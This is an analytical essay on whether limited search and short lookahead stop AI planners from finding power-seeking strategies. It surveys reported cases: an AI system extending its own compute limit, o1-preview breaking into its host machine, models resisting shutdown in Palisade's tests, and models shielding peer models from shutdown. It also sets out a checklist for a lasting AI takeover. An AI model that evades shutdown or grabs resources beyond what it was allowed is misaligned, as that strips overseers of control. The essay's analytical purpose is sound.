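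A *macro-operator* is a sequence of steps that a planner stores and reuses as a single action. Korf (1985) proposed searching for such sequences as a general way of learning. One of his examples was the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube, where ordinary subgoals don't work well because every known method has to undo earlier progress. A stored sequence can undo that progress and restore it within a single action, so the planner doesn't have to deal with the setback.

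Macro-operators, which are stored sequences of actions, shorten a plan but add options at every step. If three stored sequences of ten steps make up the 30-step plan, the planner has 23 options instead of 20 at each decision, but it makes three decisions instead of thirty. That leaves 23³, or about 12,000, possible plans. Stored sequences that don't fit the task add options without shortening the plan. The planner also has to find the sequences, but it only has to do this once and can use them in every later task.

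So far, the planner has known its subgoals in advance. The 2024 paper by Orseau and colleagues shows that it can save a lot of compute even if it only recognises signs of progress, called *clues*, when it reaches them. A clue might be a solved subtask or, for the midnight agent, a message that a change to the settings has taken effect. Some clues are misleading.

The paper's main example is a tree of 100 steps with two actions each. After 50 steps there are 1,000 clues, and only one of them is on the way to the solution. A planner that finds all the clues and then searches below each one examines at most about 1,001 × 2⁵¹ points, which is about 500 billion times fewer than 2¹⁰⁰. The paper's algorithm does this automatically. It starts a new Levin tree search at every point it visits and divides its effort among these searches according to weights, which can be larger for points that look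 like progress. In the best case, if an ordinary search takes time *T*, a search with *q* restarting points takes about *q* times the *q*-th root of *T*.

For the 30-step plan, with a policy that gives each right step a probability of 0.5, the closer bound for an ordinary search is about 2.1 billion expansions. If there are clues after steps 10 and 20, and no misleading ones, the bound falls to about 6,000. With 1,000 misleading clues, it is about 2 million. Orseau and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can, in general, avoid the extra search that misleading clues cause, because the solution could be below any of them. Their results are theoretical and don't show how a planner would learn which points deserve more weight.

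### More than one plan that works

All these examples have a single target. Usually several plans will do, and the planner needs only one of them.

How much it helps to have many successful plans depends on the type of search. In one example from the 2018 paper, each step offers two actions, the policy gives both equal probability, and half of all plans of length *d* succeed. Levin tree search still expands at least 2ᵈ points, because it works through all the shorter sequences before it reaches a successful plan. For 30 steps, that is more than a billion points. A planner that draws complete plans at random needs only two attempts on average.

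With random draws, the chance that an attempt succeeds is the combined probability of all the plans that work. If the planner knows how long a plan it needs, the expected number of expansions is at most the plan length divided by this probability. In the 30-step example, a policy that gives each right step a probability of 0.5 finds one particular plan about once in a billion attempts. If a million different plans work and each is as likely as that one, the planner succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. The expected number of expansions falls from about 32 billion to about 32,000, even though the plans are still 30 steps long.

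If the planner doesn't know the right length, it may set a limit that is too short to reach any target. The 2018 paper avoids this by varying the length of the attempts on a fixed schedule, which multiplies the compute needed by a factor that grows slowly. Drawing complete plans is also closer to what most language model agents do, since each run follows one path without keeping a list of alternatives.

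### The effective horizon

A long task can be easy, even with no policy and a single best plan, if early steps show signs of being right. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan measured how much this matters for systems that learn by trial and error. They mapped every state of 155 game environments, including short versions of Atari games, and trained two widely used learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, on each one.

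In about two thirds of the environments, the best action at each step was the one with the best average result if the player moved randomly from then on. Of the 95 environments that PPO solved, 80 had this property.

To cover harder cases, Laidlaw and colleagues define the *effective horizon*. It is based on an algorithm that tries every sequence of *k* actions, plays on at random *m* times from the end of each, and chooses its next action by the average result. For each *k*, *m* is just large enough to give the algorithm an even chance of finding the best way to play. The effective horizon is the smallest value of *k* plus the logarithm of *m*, with the number of actions as the base. This is roughly the number of steps a player has to check exhaustively before random play becomes a good enough guide. The effective horizon replaces the task's length in the exponent of the formula for how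 much practice the algorithm needs.

The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway have an effective horizon of at most 10.2. In the worst case, a game with three actions and 50 steps would take about 10²⁵ steps of practice, but the two learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, each needed fewer than 1.5 million for Freeway. Across the environments that PPO solved, estimates from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of practice it needed, where 1 would mean they ranked the environments perfectly by difficulty. The worst-case formula, which uses only the length of the task and the number of actions, had a correlation of 0.24. For DQN, the figures were 0.74 and 0.15.

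The difference depends on whether a task gives credit for partly correct plans. If the 30-step plan earns nothing until every step is right, random play almost never succeeds, so the agent can't use it to tell which first step is better. The effective horizon is then about as long as the task. If each right step earns a point, random games that begin with the right step score noticeably higher on average, even if the agent sees its total only at the end. The agent can then choose one step at a time, comparing 20 options at each of 30 steps, or 600 in total, with enough random games for each option to average out luck.

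This evidence comes from learning in games where the same action always has the same result, and may not apply directly to an agent planning on a computer network. Calculating the effective horizon also requires a complete map of the environment, which nobody has for most real tasks. But the comparison with the worst-case formula shows that length is a poor predictor of difficulty, even in simple environments.

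A short plan can even be harder to find than a long one. If a plan has three steps and the policy gives each a probability of 0.01, finding it takes between about 50,000 and 1 million expansions by the closer version of the Levin bound. The 30-step plan whose steps each have a probability of 0.9 takes at most 227. So a planner with a small budget won't necessarily miss a power-seeking strategy just because it has many more steps than the ordinary route. Whether the planner finds it also depends on how likely its policy makes those steps, whether there are signs of progress along the way, and how many other plans would work just as well.

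## Are power-seeking strategies long and rare, or short and common?

The argument from limited search starts from the premise that power-seeking strategies take many more decisions than the ordinary route. One way to test this is to count the decisions in strategies that AI systems have used.

Counting *decisive steps*, the decisions that a strategy needs and the ordinary route doesn't, is fairer than counting every action, since one command can replace thirty clicks. In the midnight case, SSL has two decisive steps, both on the scheduler. Launching the simulation doesn't count, because the ordinary route also ends with it. It also matters whether the opening was in plain view, what the instructions said about it, and how often the system used it.

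### A button in a warehouse

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes a simulated warehouse in which an agent moves one cell at a time towards a goal. The route passes through a narrow corridor, where an interruption stops the agent half the time and holds it until the episode ends. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per time step, for up to 100 steps. The designers want an agent that ignores the button, but nothing in the reward discourages pressing it.

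*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) describes a task in which an agent can take a direct route of 8 moves or a 12-move route over a button. On the direct route, the agent scores 42 if it gets through and −100 if it is stopped, for an average of −29. The button route always scores 38. This power-seeking strategy has one decisive step, and it takes four more moves than the direct route but scores 67 points more on average.

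For a planner that tries every sequence, the four extra moves would multiply the number of sequences by 256, from about 65,000 sequences of 8 moves to 16.8 million of 12. But the grid has only 56 cells, and the button is either pressed or not, so a planner that recognises states it has already reached has at most 112 combinations of position and button state to examine.

Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on the grid for a million steps each. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not, because it learns the value of a route as if it could always follow it to the end. The interruptions therefore don't count against the corridor, and more search would not have changed that.

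Gallego repeated the experiment with two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models received a description of the grid and the possible actions, but no safety objective, and had to write out all their moves at once. Without safety feedback, Claude consistently took the 12-move route over the button. Gemini rarely stepped on the button, but its median score was only 13 or 14, so it may have been worse at the task. Gallego then gave Claude warnings that marked certain steps as dangerous without explaining why. Claude wrote itself a rule to avoid the button and switched from the 12-move route to the 8-move route.

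A second repetition, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), includes what looks like a real failure to find the strategy. It gave four models only the grid, the agent's identity and the list of actions. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an almost perfect safety score because it walked straight into the interruption. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an item to collect and, when the cell stopped it, concluded that it had picked the item up. Because its good behaviour depended on this mistake, a model that understood the grid better might well behave worse.

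### Two openings that nobody planned

The researchers put the button in the warehouse on purpose, but in two cases from 2024, the developers unintentionally gave the system an opening.

The AI Scientist, built by researchers at the company Sakana AI and two universities, uses language models to propose research ideas, run experiments and write papers. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, includes one by the system's developers. They had given the system two hours to run its code, and some experiments ran too long. In one run, the system responded by changing the limit to four hours. In another, it made its program restart itself, which led to an endless loop and a crash.

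The AI Scientist had the same choice as the midnight agent: make its code faster or take more computing time than its developers had granted. The power-seeking strategy was probably shorter in this case. Speeding up an experiment can take many edits and tests, while changing the limit took one edit to code that the system was already allowed to modify. The developers don't report telling the system to leave the limit alone. They say attempts to change it happened "occasionally" and were easy to spot. The system wrote hundreds of papers in a week, but the developers don't give a count of the attempts, so we can't calculate a rate.

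The same collection includes a case from nuclear fusion that comes close to power-seeking. A learned controller kept the hot plasma in a reactor stable by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The coils were on the controller's list of permitted actions, so this was not power-seeking, but it shows that bringing in an extra resource can take little planning. The team took the coils off the list and retrained the controller, which removed the strategy from the tree.

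The other 2024 case took more steps. OpenAI was testing o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1, on security exercises in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of text from a deliberately vulnerable program. In one exercise, a bug kept the program from starting. OpenAI's *o1 system card* breaks the model's attempt into five steps. The model tried to connect to the program, explored the network, found that a configuration mistake gave it access to the machine hosting the exercise, used that machine to start a modified copy of the program, and read the text. Only the first step was part of the ordinary route, so the strategy had four decisive steps.

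The opening wasn't visible at first, but the model found it after looking around once. The exercise was to break into the program, not the machine that hosted it. OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the normal range of troubleshooting, but also said it reflected key elements of power seeking, because the model gathered more resources when it could not reach its goal as intended. OpenAI reported this as one noteworthy example and did not say how often such behaviour occurred. The model made 12 attempts at each of more than a hundred exercises, but most of the exercises presumably had neither the bug nor an opening like this one. The model also had not yet had the safety training OpenAI gives its models before release.

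Both cases involved systems less capable than current ones. A much larger incident followed in 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes a simplified reproduction with four stages, the last of which still takes several steps.

### Thirteen models and a shutdown warning

The most detailed figures on language models resisting shutdown come from 2025 experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. Thorstad (2026) summarises the design in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thirteen models had to solve a list of maths problems, requesting each new problem with a command. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next request would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

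The model had access to the machine, so it could stop the shutdown with a single change. The warning also stated exactly what was about to happen, so the model hardly had to search for the obstacle.

With no instruction about how to respond, 8 of the 13 models interfered at least once in 1,000 trials, as the news site ScienceAlert reports. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, did so in 88% to 95% of trials. After an instruction to allow the shutdown, Thorstad gives rates of 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5. (ScienceAlert still lists GPT-5 among the models that resisted when told to permit shutdown. The 0% may be rounded, or the list may include other versions of the instruction.) Grok 4 was much more persistent:

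| Instruction to Grok 4 | Share of trials in which it resisted |
|---|---|
| None about shutdown | 93% |
| Allow the shutdown | 72% |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
| Allow it with priority over literally any other instruction | 2% |
| Allow it, with the instruction in the system prompt | 97% |

The *system prompt* contains a developer's standing instructions, which should carry more authority than a user's message. Moving the instruction there made most of the models more likely to resist, and nobody has a good explanation for this. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to stop AI agents, cites the result to support the view that an instruction is only one more consideration for a model to weigh.

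The strategy had the same number of steps under every instruction, so its length can't explain why Grok 4 used it in 97% of trials under one instruction and 2% under another. The most natural reading is that the models easily found the strategy and that the wording affected whether they chose it. However, the rates alone can't rule out that the wording also changed which actions the models' learned policies proposed.

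The compliant models are evidence for the same conclusion. ScienceAlert reports that Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always allowed the shutdown unless the researchers explicitly told them to avoid it. These models could apparently find a way to resist once they had a reason to, although the idea of trying came from the instruction.

Schlatter and colleagues think the models most likely resisted because of a drive to complete tasks, since training rewards models for solving problems and getting around obstacles. Some of the models wrote that they resisted so they could finish the maths problems. Another possible explanation is that the models tend to preserve themselves. According to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*, models resisted more often when told that they would never run again. The former OpenAI employee Steven Adler pointed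 out that survival is an important step towards many different goals. Survival could therefore be a means of finishing the task, so the two explanations may overlap.

The third explanation is that the models were confused about what they had been asked to do. Thorstad describes a follow-up in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to request problems. Resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when the team gave a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace the model, which would be wiped. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong survival drive, and some of the resistance in the original experiments may have come from models that thought they were supposed to finish the problems.

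Thorstad gives further reasons for caution. The experiments involved one task and no significant harm, and once the models had been told to comply, it was mostly one model that kept interfering with shutdown. His caution seems right for judging whether the results support fears of a catastrophe. Much less evidence is needed to judge whether models can find such strategies, since even a confused model that interferes with its shutdown has found a one-step way to do so.

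Later tests replace maths problems with other tasks. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request partway through recordings of agents doing software work, and tests seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. An agent can interpret the request as an order from an authorised operator or as an outsider's attempt to hijack it. Ignoring the request might be right in the second case, so the rate of non-compliance is not necessarily the rate of power-seeking.

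Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz studied a stranger variant, which the Croatian news site tportal covers in *AI agenti nisu neutralni*. They gave seven models routine jobs, such as deleting files from a server, that would also lead to another model being shut down. The models often protected the other model without being told to. Gemini 3 Flash almost always tried to prevent the shutdown by changing the system's settings, while Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly. These strategies were short too, but it is unclear whether they count as power-seeking in the sense used here, because protecting the other model isn't obviously a means to anything else.

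### What a lasting takeover would take

All these systems gained something small, and people could take it back easily. The premise fares better for a lasting takeover, in which an AI system gains control of large resources and keeps it while people try to stop it. Nobody has observed one. At a minimum, the system would need:

- a copy of its own *weights*, the numbers that make up the model, outside its developer's control;
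- accounts and passwords that keep working;
- money, or some other way to pay for services;
- computers powerful enough to run on;
- a network connection that nobody cuts off;
- a way to keep all of these after people notice and respond.

This list draws on *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary rather than a research paper. Hetzscholdt judges that no leading model can yet copy itself and survive independently from start to finish, mainly because of identity checks and the difficulty of staying in place. Experiments have tested single items on the list. For example, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), researchers told AI systems to copy themselves onto another machine. This tested whether a system can carry out one part of the plan when it is given both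 the idea and access to the machine.

If each of the six items took five decisive steps (a made-up number), the whole strategy would take thirty. Even a system that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would complete all thirty only about 21% of the time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists compounding errors among the problems with agents carrying out plans with many steps. Opposition makes success even less likely, because a person who notices the first few steps can block the rest.

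Such a strategy isn't necessarily hard to find. The items on the list are obvious subgoals, so the system could replace one long search with six much shorter ones. It could also wait to see how people respond before planning the next part. The subgoals might still interfere with each other, and the system would need to recognise a good position when it reached one. But much of the protection against a takeover may come from the difficulty of carrying out the plan, which a limit on search doesn't increase.

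### Counting the steps

| Case | What the system sought | Decisive steps | Was the opening visible? | What the instructions said | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch grid, 2017 | To avoid interruption | 1 | Yes, a button on the grid | Nothing against pressing it | A2C learned it, Rainbow didn't |
| Same grid, 2026 (Gallego's version) | To avoid interruption | 1 | Yes | Nothing against pressing it | Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently, Gemini 3 Flash rarely |
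| AI Scientist, 2024 | Two more hours of computing | 1 | Yes, in code it could edit | A two-hour limit | "Occasionally" |
| o1-preview, 2024 | Access to the host machine | 4 | After one look around | To break into a different target | One reported attempt |
| Palisade's experiments, 2025 | To keep running | 1 | Yes, a warning announced the shutdown | From nothing to a top-priority order to comply | From 0% to 97%, depending on model and wording |
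| Lasting takeover | Large resources, kept against resistance | Unknown, probably dozens | Not as a single opening | Not applicable | Never observed |

Several power-seeking strategies were one decision away from the ordinary route, so the premise that such strategies are always long is false. The argument from limited search works only if the planner can't find any power-seeking strategy.

The table can't show what share of all power-seeking strategies are short, because short ones are much more likely to end up in it. Researchers who build a test usually put the opening within reach, since they learn little from a test in which nothing happens. A system also has more chances to fail at a long strategy before anyone records a success. Nobody knows how many ordinary runs contained an opening that the system missed or ignored. The AI Scientist and o1-preview cases are the most informative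 on this question because their openings were accidental, but there are only two.

The short strategies also gained very little power. Two extra hours on a machine is far less power than control over a company's computers, and the premise that power-seeking strategies are long and rare becomes more plausible as the amount of power grows. An engineer could reasonably expect a limited planner to miss a thirty-step scheme that it has no guidance for, but she has much less reason to expect it to miss a time limit that it can edit.

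### Most of the plans that work

A strategy can be easy to find because it is short or because many versions of it would work. The AI safety writer Rob Bensinger made a strong claim of the second kind in 2023. Suppose we draw a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with shorter plans given more weight, and we know only that it would achieve some extremely ambitious goal, such as inventing a high-speed computer emulation of a whole human brain. Bensinger thinks that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone. On this view, the danger comes from the task itself, even if the AI doesn't hate people.

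In the midnight case, only two of the 27 plans meet the deadline, and one of them takes the colleagues' machines. Power-seeking is therefore rare among all plans, at 1 in 27, but common among successful plans, at 1 in 2. A longer power-seeking strategy can still be common among successful plans even if shorter plans get more weight. Suppose using the scheduler takes four steps, but ten different versions of that plan work. If each extra step cuts a plan's weight to a third, the ten versions together still make up about 77% of the successful weight.

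Alex Turner, whose doctoral research was about where instrumental convergence comes from, replied to this line of argument in January 2026. He first distinguishes instrumental convergence, which is about most goals, from Bensinger's claim about most plans for a single, very hard goal. Turner calls Bensinger's claim *success-conditioned convergence*.

His main objection is that "most plans" has no meaning until someone specifies how likely each plan is. Weighting plans by length is one way to do that, and it is an assumption about how an AI comes up with plans. An AI with a strong aversion to lying would have the same possible plans but choose different ones.

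In the made-up policy for the midnight agent, training on programmers' work leads it to start with code 90% of the time and with the scheduler 2% of the time. If the later steps are equally likely on both routes, about 2% of its successful plans take the colleagues' machines. Training on administrators' work might swap the two probabilities, which would raise that share to about 98% without changing the tree.

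Turner accepts that the world limits which plans can succeed. He describes this with the *alignment tax*, the chance of success that a planner gives up by considering only safe plans. If no safe plan works, any attempt at the task is dangerous, whatever the planner's design. If safe plans are easy to find, any danger comes from the planner. Most tasks probably fall in between, where the world determines the size of the tax and the planner's design determines whether the planner accepts it. He also allows that training an AI hard for success might by default produce a planner that picks dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them.

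A commenter on his post answered with an example from physics. Two equal containers of gas are connected by an open sliding door, and someone closes it. The person will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on the left, because very few of the possible arrangements put that many there. With 10,000 particles, the chance of success is less than 1 in 10²². In principle, a device could track every particle and move the door fast enough to let them through in only one direction, but counting arrangements is still a good first explanation of why an ordinary person would fail. The commenter thought the same might be true of AI and very ambitious goals, but didn't claim to know. Turner partly agreed, and said that how much the planner matters depends on the task.

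The person at the door is a poor analogy for a trained AI, because training is meant to make some plans far more likely than others. Even a change of wording can have a large effect. In Palisade's experiments, it cut Grok 4's rate of shutdown resistance from 97% to 2%, though the same plans were available. This supports Turner's view for easy tasks. Bensinger's claim is about goals far beyond any in the table, and there is no comparable evidence for those.

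If Bensinger is right about such goals, a small search budget offers little protection. Suppose that 99% of the successful plans a planner would generate are dangerous, and that it draws plans at random until one works or its budget runs out. A smaller budget makes the planner less likely to find a plan that works, but if it finds one, that plan is still 99% likely to be dangerous. Finding a safe plan that works takes about 100 times as many draws on average as finding any plan that works.

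## Does short lookahead weaken the pull towards power, or strengthen it?

Short lookahead could either weaken or strengthen a planner's pull towards power. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead might not foresee anything that extra power would help it do, and so have no reason to seek it. Or, because it can't see how things end, it might prefer positions that leave it many options, and so seek power even when its task doesn't call for it. Most of the mathematics of power-seeking is about planners that look ahead to the end, and only some of it applies to planners with short lookahead.

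### Planners that always find the best plan

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe made up of separate regions. An agent spends resources to act in each region and may gain new resources by doing so. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens to one of the regions, can take resources from it without a lasting loss, and could use them to do better elsewhere. They prove that every optimal strategy then takes resources from that region. For an agent that cares only about its weather simulation, the colleagues' machines are such a region.

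In the toy example, each region is a row of zeros and ones, and the agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn any digit, destroying it to gain one unit of energy, and can spend one unit to turn a zero into a one. As long as the other regions contain enough zeros, an optimal agent burns all the digits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about.

This result depends on lookahead. If the agent starts without energy, burning a digit gains it nothing until the next step, when it can spend the energy. A planner that looks one step ahead therefore has no reason to burn anything, while one that looks two steps ahead starts burning immediately.

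Benson-Tilsen and Soares intend their model to show what a sufficiently powerful agent would do, "assuming it could find some way to do it". The agent gets the best of all feasible strategies without having to search for it. They acknowledge that real algorithms need heuristics and approximations, and that their result may have little bearing on which strategies a limited algorithm will find.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, also study optimal agents, but they consider many goals at once. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a goal assigns a reward to each state. They define the *POWER* of a state as, roughly, the average reward per step that a perfect planner could earn from that state onward, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose each reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the agent is very patient. A state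 then has POWER 1/2 if the agent must stay there, as after a shutdown, 2/3 if the agent can choose between two states to settle in, and 3/4 if it can choose among three.

To show that most goals favour having more options, Turner and colleagues swap rewards between states. Say that going left leads to one final state and going right leads to two. If a goal makes left the better choice, swapping the reward on the left with one of those on the right gives a goal that makes right the better choice. Goals that favour left therefore can't outnumber goals that favour right. They are counting possible goals, and they acknowledge that designers don't pick goals at random.

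The strength of these results depends on the discount factor. The broadest theorem, which implies that agents tend to avoid shutdown in many environments, holds only at a factor of 1, where delay doesn't matter. Another result holds at every discount factor, but only if the options on one side include an exact copy of the options on the other, which is hard to satisfy. At a factor of 0, the agent cares only about the next reward. If one door leads to a single room and another to a suite of ten, an agent with a random goal is equally likely to prefer either door, because it compares only the first room behind each.

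### A short horizon makes power local

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo computed POWER for agents in small mazes, where the agent could move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. With a discount factor of 0.01, a reward two steps away counts for a hundredth as much as a reward one step away. POWER was then highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it was about the same at every junction. With a discount factor of 0.99, POWER was highest in a few cells near the middle of the maze. From one of those cells, the agent could reach any other cell in at most seven steps, while from a junction near the edge it needed at least ten to reach the far corner. Harris and Suo found the same pattern on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

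The short-sighted agent's POWER values are easy to check in the extreme case where only the next step counts. The agent has two options at a dead end (leave or stay), three in a corridor and four at a three-way junction, so its POWER is 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 respectively. Some positions still give the agent more POWER than others when the horizon is short, but only because of what is right next to them.

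POWER is concentrated in the middle of the maze only in relative terms, and the absolute differences can be small. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can always step from one state to another and back, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most one minus the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent has little reason to hurry to the middle, since it can reach its favourite cell from anywhere in the maze. A long horizon matters far more for steps that the agent can't undo.

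Shutdown is such a step. Suppose an agent is in a corridor cell next to an off switch, on a grid of 220 cells, and we draw rewards at random for every cell and for the shutdown state. If the agent cares only about the next step, it can stay, move either way or press the switch, so pressing the switch is best in one draw out of four. If it is perfectly patient, it can settle in any of the 220 cells or shut down, so pressing the switch is best in one draw out of 221.

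The same calculation works for limited lookahead. In a long corridor, a planner that looks *k* steps ahead can see 2*k* + 1 cells, counting its own. If it heads for the best state in view, it presses the shutdown switch for one in every 2*k* + 2 goals, or one in 22 with a lookahead of ten. A planner with a shorter lookahead accepts shutdown for more goals because it sees fewer alternatives.

### Agents that settle for less than the best

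Real agents are rarely optimal, but an agent doesn't have to be optimal to tend towards power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with *retargetability*, which means that changing an agent's goal changes its behaviour. An agent is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if, for every goal that makes it favour A, rearranging the values that the goal gives to outcomes can make it favour B. The more rearrangements that do this for each such goal, the stronger the tendency towards B.

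In their simplest example, the computer game character Pac-Man can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and the goal gives these outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest value in two of the six possible orders and a fruit does in the other four, so an agent that picks the best outcome survives for most goals. An agent that always chooses death whatever its goal isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

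Turner argued that *satisficers*, agents that accept any outcome that is good enough, show the same tendency. Suppose Pac-Man picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5. In four of the six orders, death and one fruit are both acceptable, so he dies half the time. In the other two, he always survives. On average, he survives two thirds of the time, as often as the agent that picks the best outcome.

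This satisficer has a low threshold for what counts as acceptable, but its search isn't limited, because it draws from the full list of acceptable outcomes. If the row-by-row planner instead stops at the first acceptable plan it finds, it takes the ordinary route, CCL, no matter how many acceptable plans are further down the diagram.

Turner thinks that the theorems still cover a limited planner if, among the things it knows how to do, there are enough that require power. He also gives a case where they fail. If only two actions out of a trillion lead to a certain outcome, an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never try them. Giving it a goal that rewards this outcome won't change what it does. (The way a planner generates plans is also at the centre of his 2026 reply to Bensinger.)

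The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge shows the effect of limited search on a larger scale. The player explores a temple and collects items such as keys and swords. Suppose each goal assigns a value to the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so for most goals an optimal planner would leave the room. But a planner with five actions to choose from at each step would have to check about 10⁶⁹⁹ sequences to find the best screen by exhaustive search.

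Turner and Tadepalli then consider learning algorithms that receive a reward for each item they hold at the end. DQN, the older learning algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues also tested, explores too poorly to get out of the first room. No choice of item values can make it leave, so it isn't retargetable in this respect. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find a sword there, and it will leave the first room if swords are worth more than keys. Go-Explore explores much more of the game, so it can be redirected to even more outcomes.

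Pressing buttons at random doesn't get a player far either, because leaving the first room takes a precise series of moves. But a planner that picked a final screen at random and knew how to reach it would nearly always leave the room. Power makes more outcomes possible, but their number affects only planners that can find a way to reach them.

From examples like these, Turner and Tadepalli conclude that better exploration makes an algorithm more retargetable and so, in general, more likely to seek power, though they describe extending this to real-world agents as speculation. They also thought in 2022 that training agents was not yet dangerous, because agents of this type couldn't learn such complex sequences of actions. In later cases, AI models needed only one to four decisive steps to gain access to a host machine or interfere with a shutdown, so difficulty learning complex sequences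 no longer prevents power-seeking that takes only a few steps.

### Options that power can't rank

Even a planner with unlimited lookahead won't always prefer more power, because it isn't always clear which option gives more. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the set of *lotteries* (assignments of probabilities to possible outcomes) it can bring about. One position clearly gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and more. Survival usually passes this test, since an agent that is still running can nearly always choose to do nothing. In many real choices, no option passes, because each opens some possibilities and closes others.

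In a version of Tarsney's main example with ten possible outcomes, an agent chooses between two options. The first lets it rule out one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely, at about 11% each. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 25% and leaves the other nine at about 8% each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one should take the first option, which guarantees a good result, because the second carries a risk of about 8%. An agent that wants just one of the ten outcomes should take the second option, which gives it a 25% chance instead of about 11%.

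So no single judgment about which option gives more power would predict both agents' choices. Tarsney proves that any complete ranking of options by power has the same problem.

Tarsney's agents see their whole decision tree, but the result also matters for agents that don't. Ranking options by power predicts choices better when near-absolute power is within reach, but that is many steps away for any current system. A short-sighted planner mostly sees modest gains in power, such as a faster machine or a longer time limit, and these often come with trade-offs. The argument from instrumental convergence is therefore less useful for predicting what such a planner will do, though it still works where one option is plainly better. For example, two more hours of computing with no visible drawback would help with most tasks.

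### Scoring the point where the search stops

An agent with short lookahead can't foresee distant rewards, even if it would value them highly. This differs from having a low discount factor, which means giving little weight to distant rewards that the agent can foresee. Turner draws this distinction in a comment under *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. His theorems are about the discount factor, and assume that the agent computes the best policy for whatever factor it has. He agrees with a reader that gaining power is "a good heuristic" for an agent that can only plan a few steps ahead.

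A planner with short lookahead has to compare positions before it has computed where they lead. Suppose it can either enter a dead end that gives a reward of 1 immediately, or take a passage to a hub with four exits, one of which leads to a reward of 5 on the fourth step.

```
              step 1        step 2       step 3      step 4

         ┌─ dead end: 1
start ───┤
         │                          ┌─── exit ────── reward: 5
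         │                          ├─── exit ────── nothing
         └─ passage ─────── hub ────┤
                                    ├─── exit ────── nothing
                                    └─── exit ────── nothing
```

A planner that looks two steps ahead finds 1 point on one side and 0 on the other, so it takes the 1. A planner that looks four steps ahead finds the 5 and goes to the hub. Now suppose the first planner still looks two steps ahead, but adds half a point for each exit from the place where its search stops.

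| Planner | Dead end | Hub | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead of two, rewards only | 1 | 0 | Dead end |
| Lookahead of four, rewards only | 1 | 5 | Hub |
| Lookahead of two, plus half a point per exit | 1 | 2 | Hub |

The third planner reaches the hub without any extra lookahead because it counts exits. If there were four actions at every step, it would have to compare up to 256 sequences with a lookahead of four, but only 16 with a lookahead of two. If each exit were worth less than a quarter of a point, the planner would still take the reward of 1 point.

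Valuing exits this way can be reasonable. Suppose each exit has the same independent chance of leading to a reward of 5. Once the planner reaches the hub, it can look two steps ahead again and see which exits lead to that reward. Going to the hub is then better on average than taking the reward of 1 if each exit's chance is more than about 5%.

Designers of game programs have long used the same idea. Claude Shannon's 1950 design for a chess program couldn't search to the end of the game, so it scored positions instead. The score came mainly from the pieces on the board, with one point for a pawn, but each legal move also added a tenth of a point. The number of legal moves a player has is called *mobility*, and a player with more of it is usually in a better position.

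The two planners that go to the hub do so for different reasons. Without the reward of 5, the planner with a lookahead of four will see that the hub leads to no reward and take the 1. The planner that counts exits will still go to the hub, at least until it gets close enough to see that there is no reward there. Its preference for options doesn't depend on the goal, so it can pursue options when a planner with more lookahead would not.

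The post with Turner's comment gives a second example. A student can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career and still leaves college open afterwards. Trade school gives the student more power. For a choice of this form, Turner and colleagues calculate a POWER of 3/4 for trade school and 2/3 for college. If rewards are drawn at random, a student who can plan a whole career starts at trade school only a third of the time, because otherwise the best career is one that college reaches sooner, while a student who simply picks the position with more POWER always starts at trade school.

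### Measuring how much an agent can do

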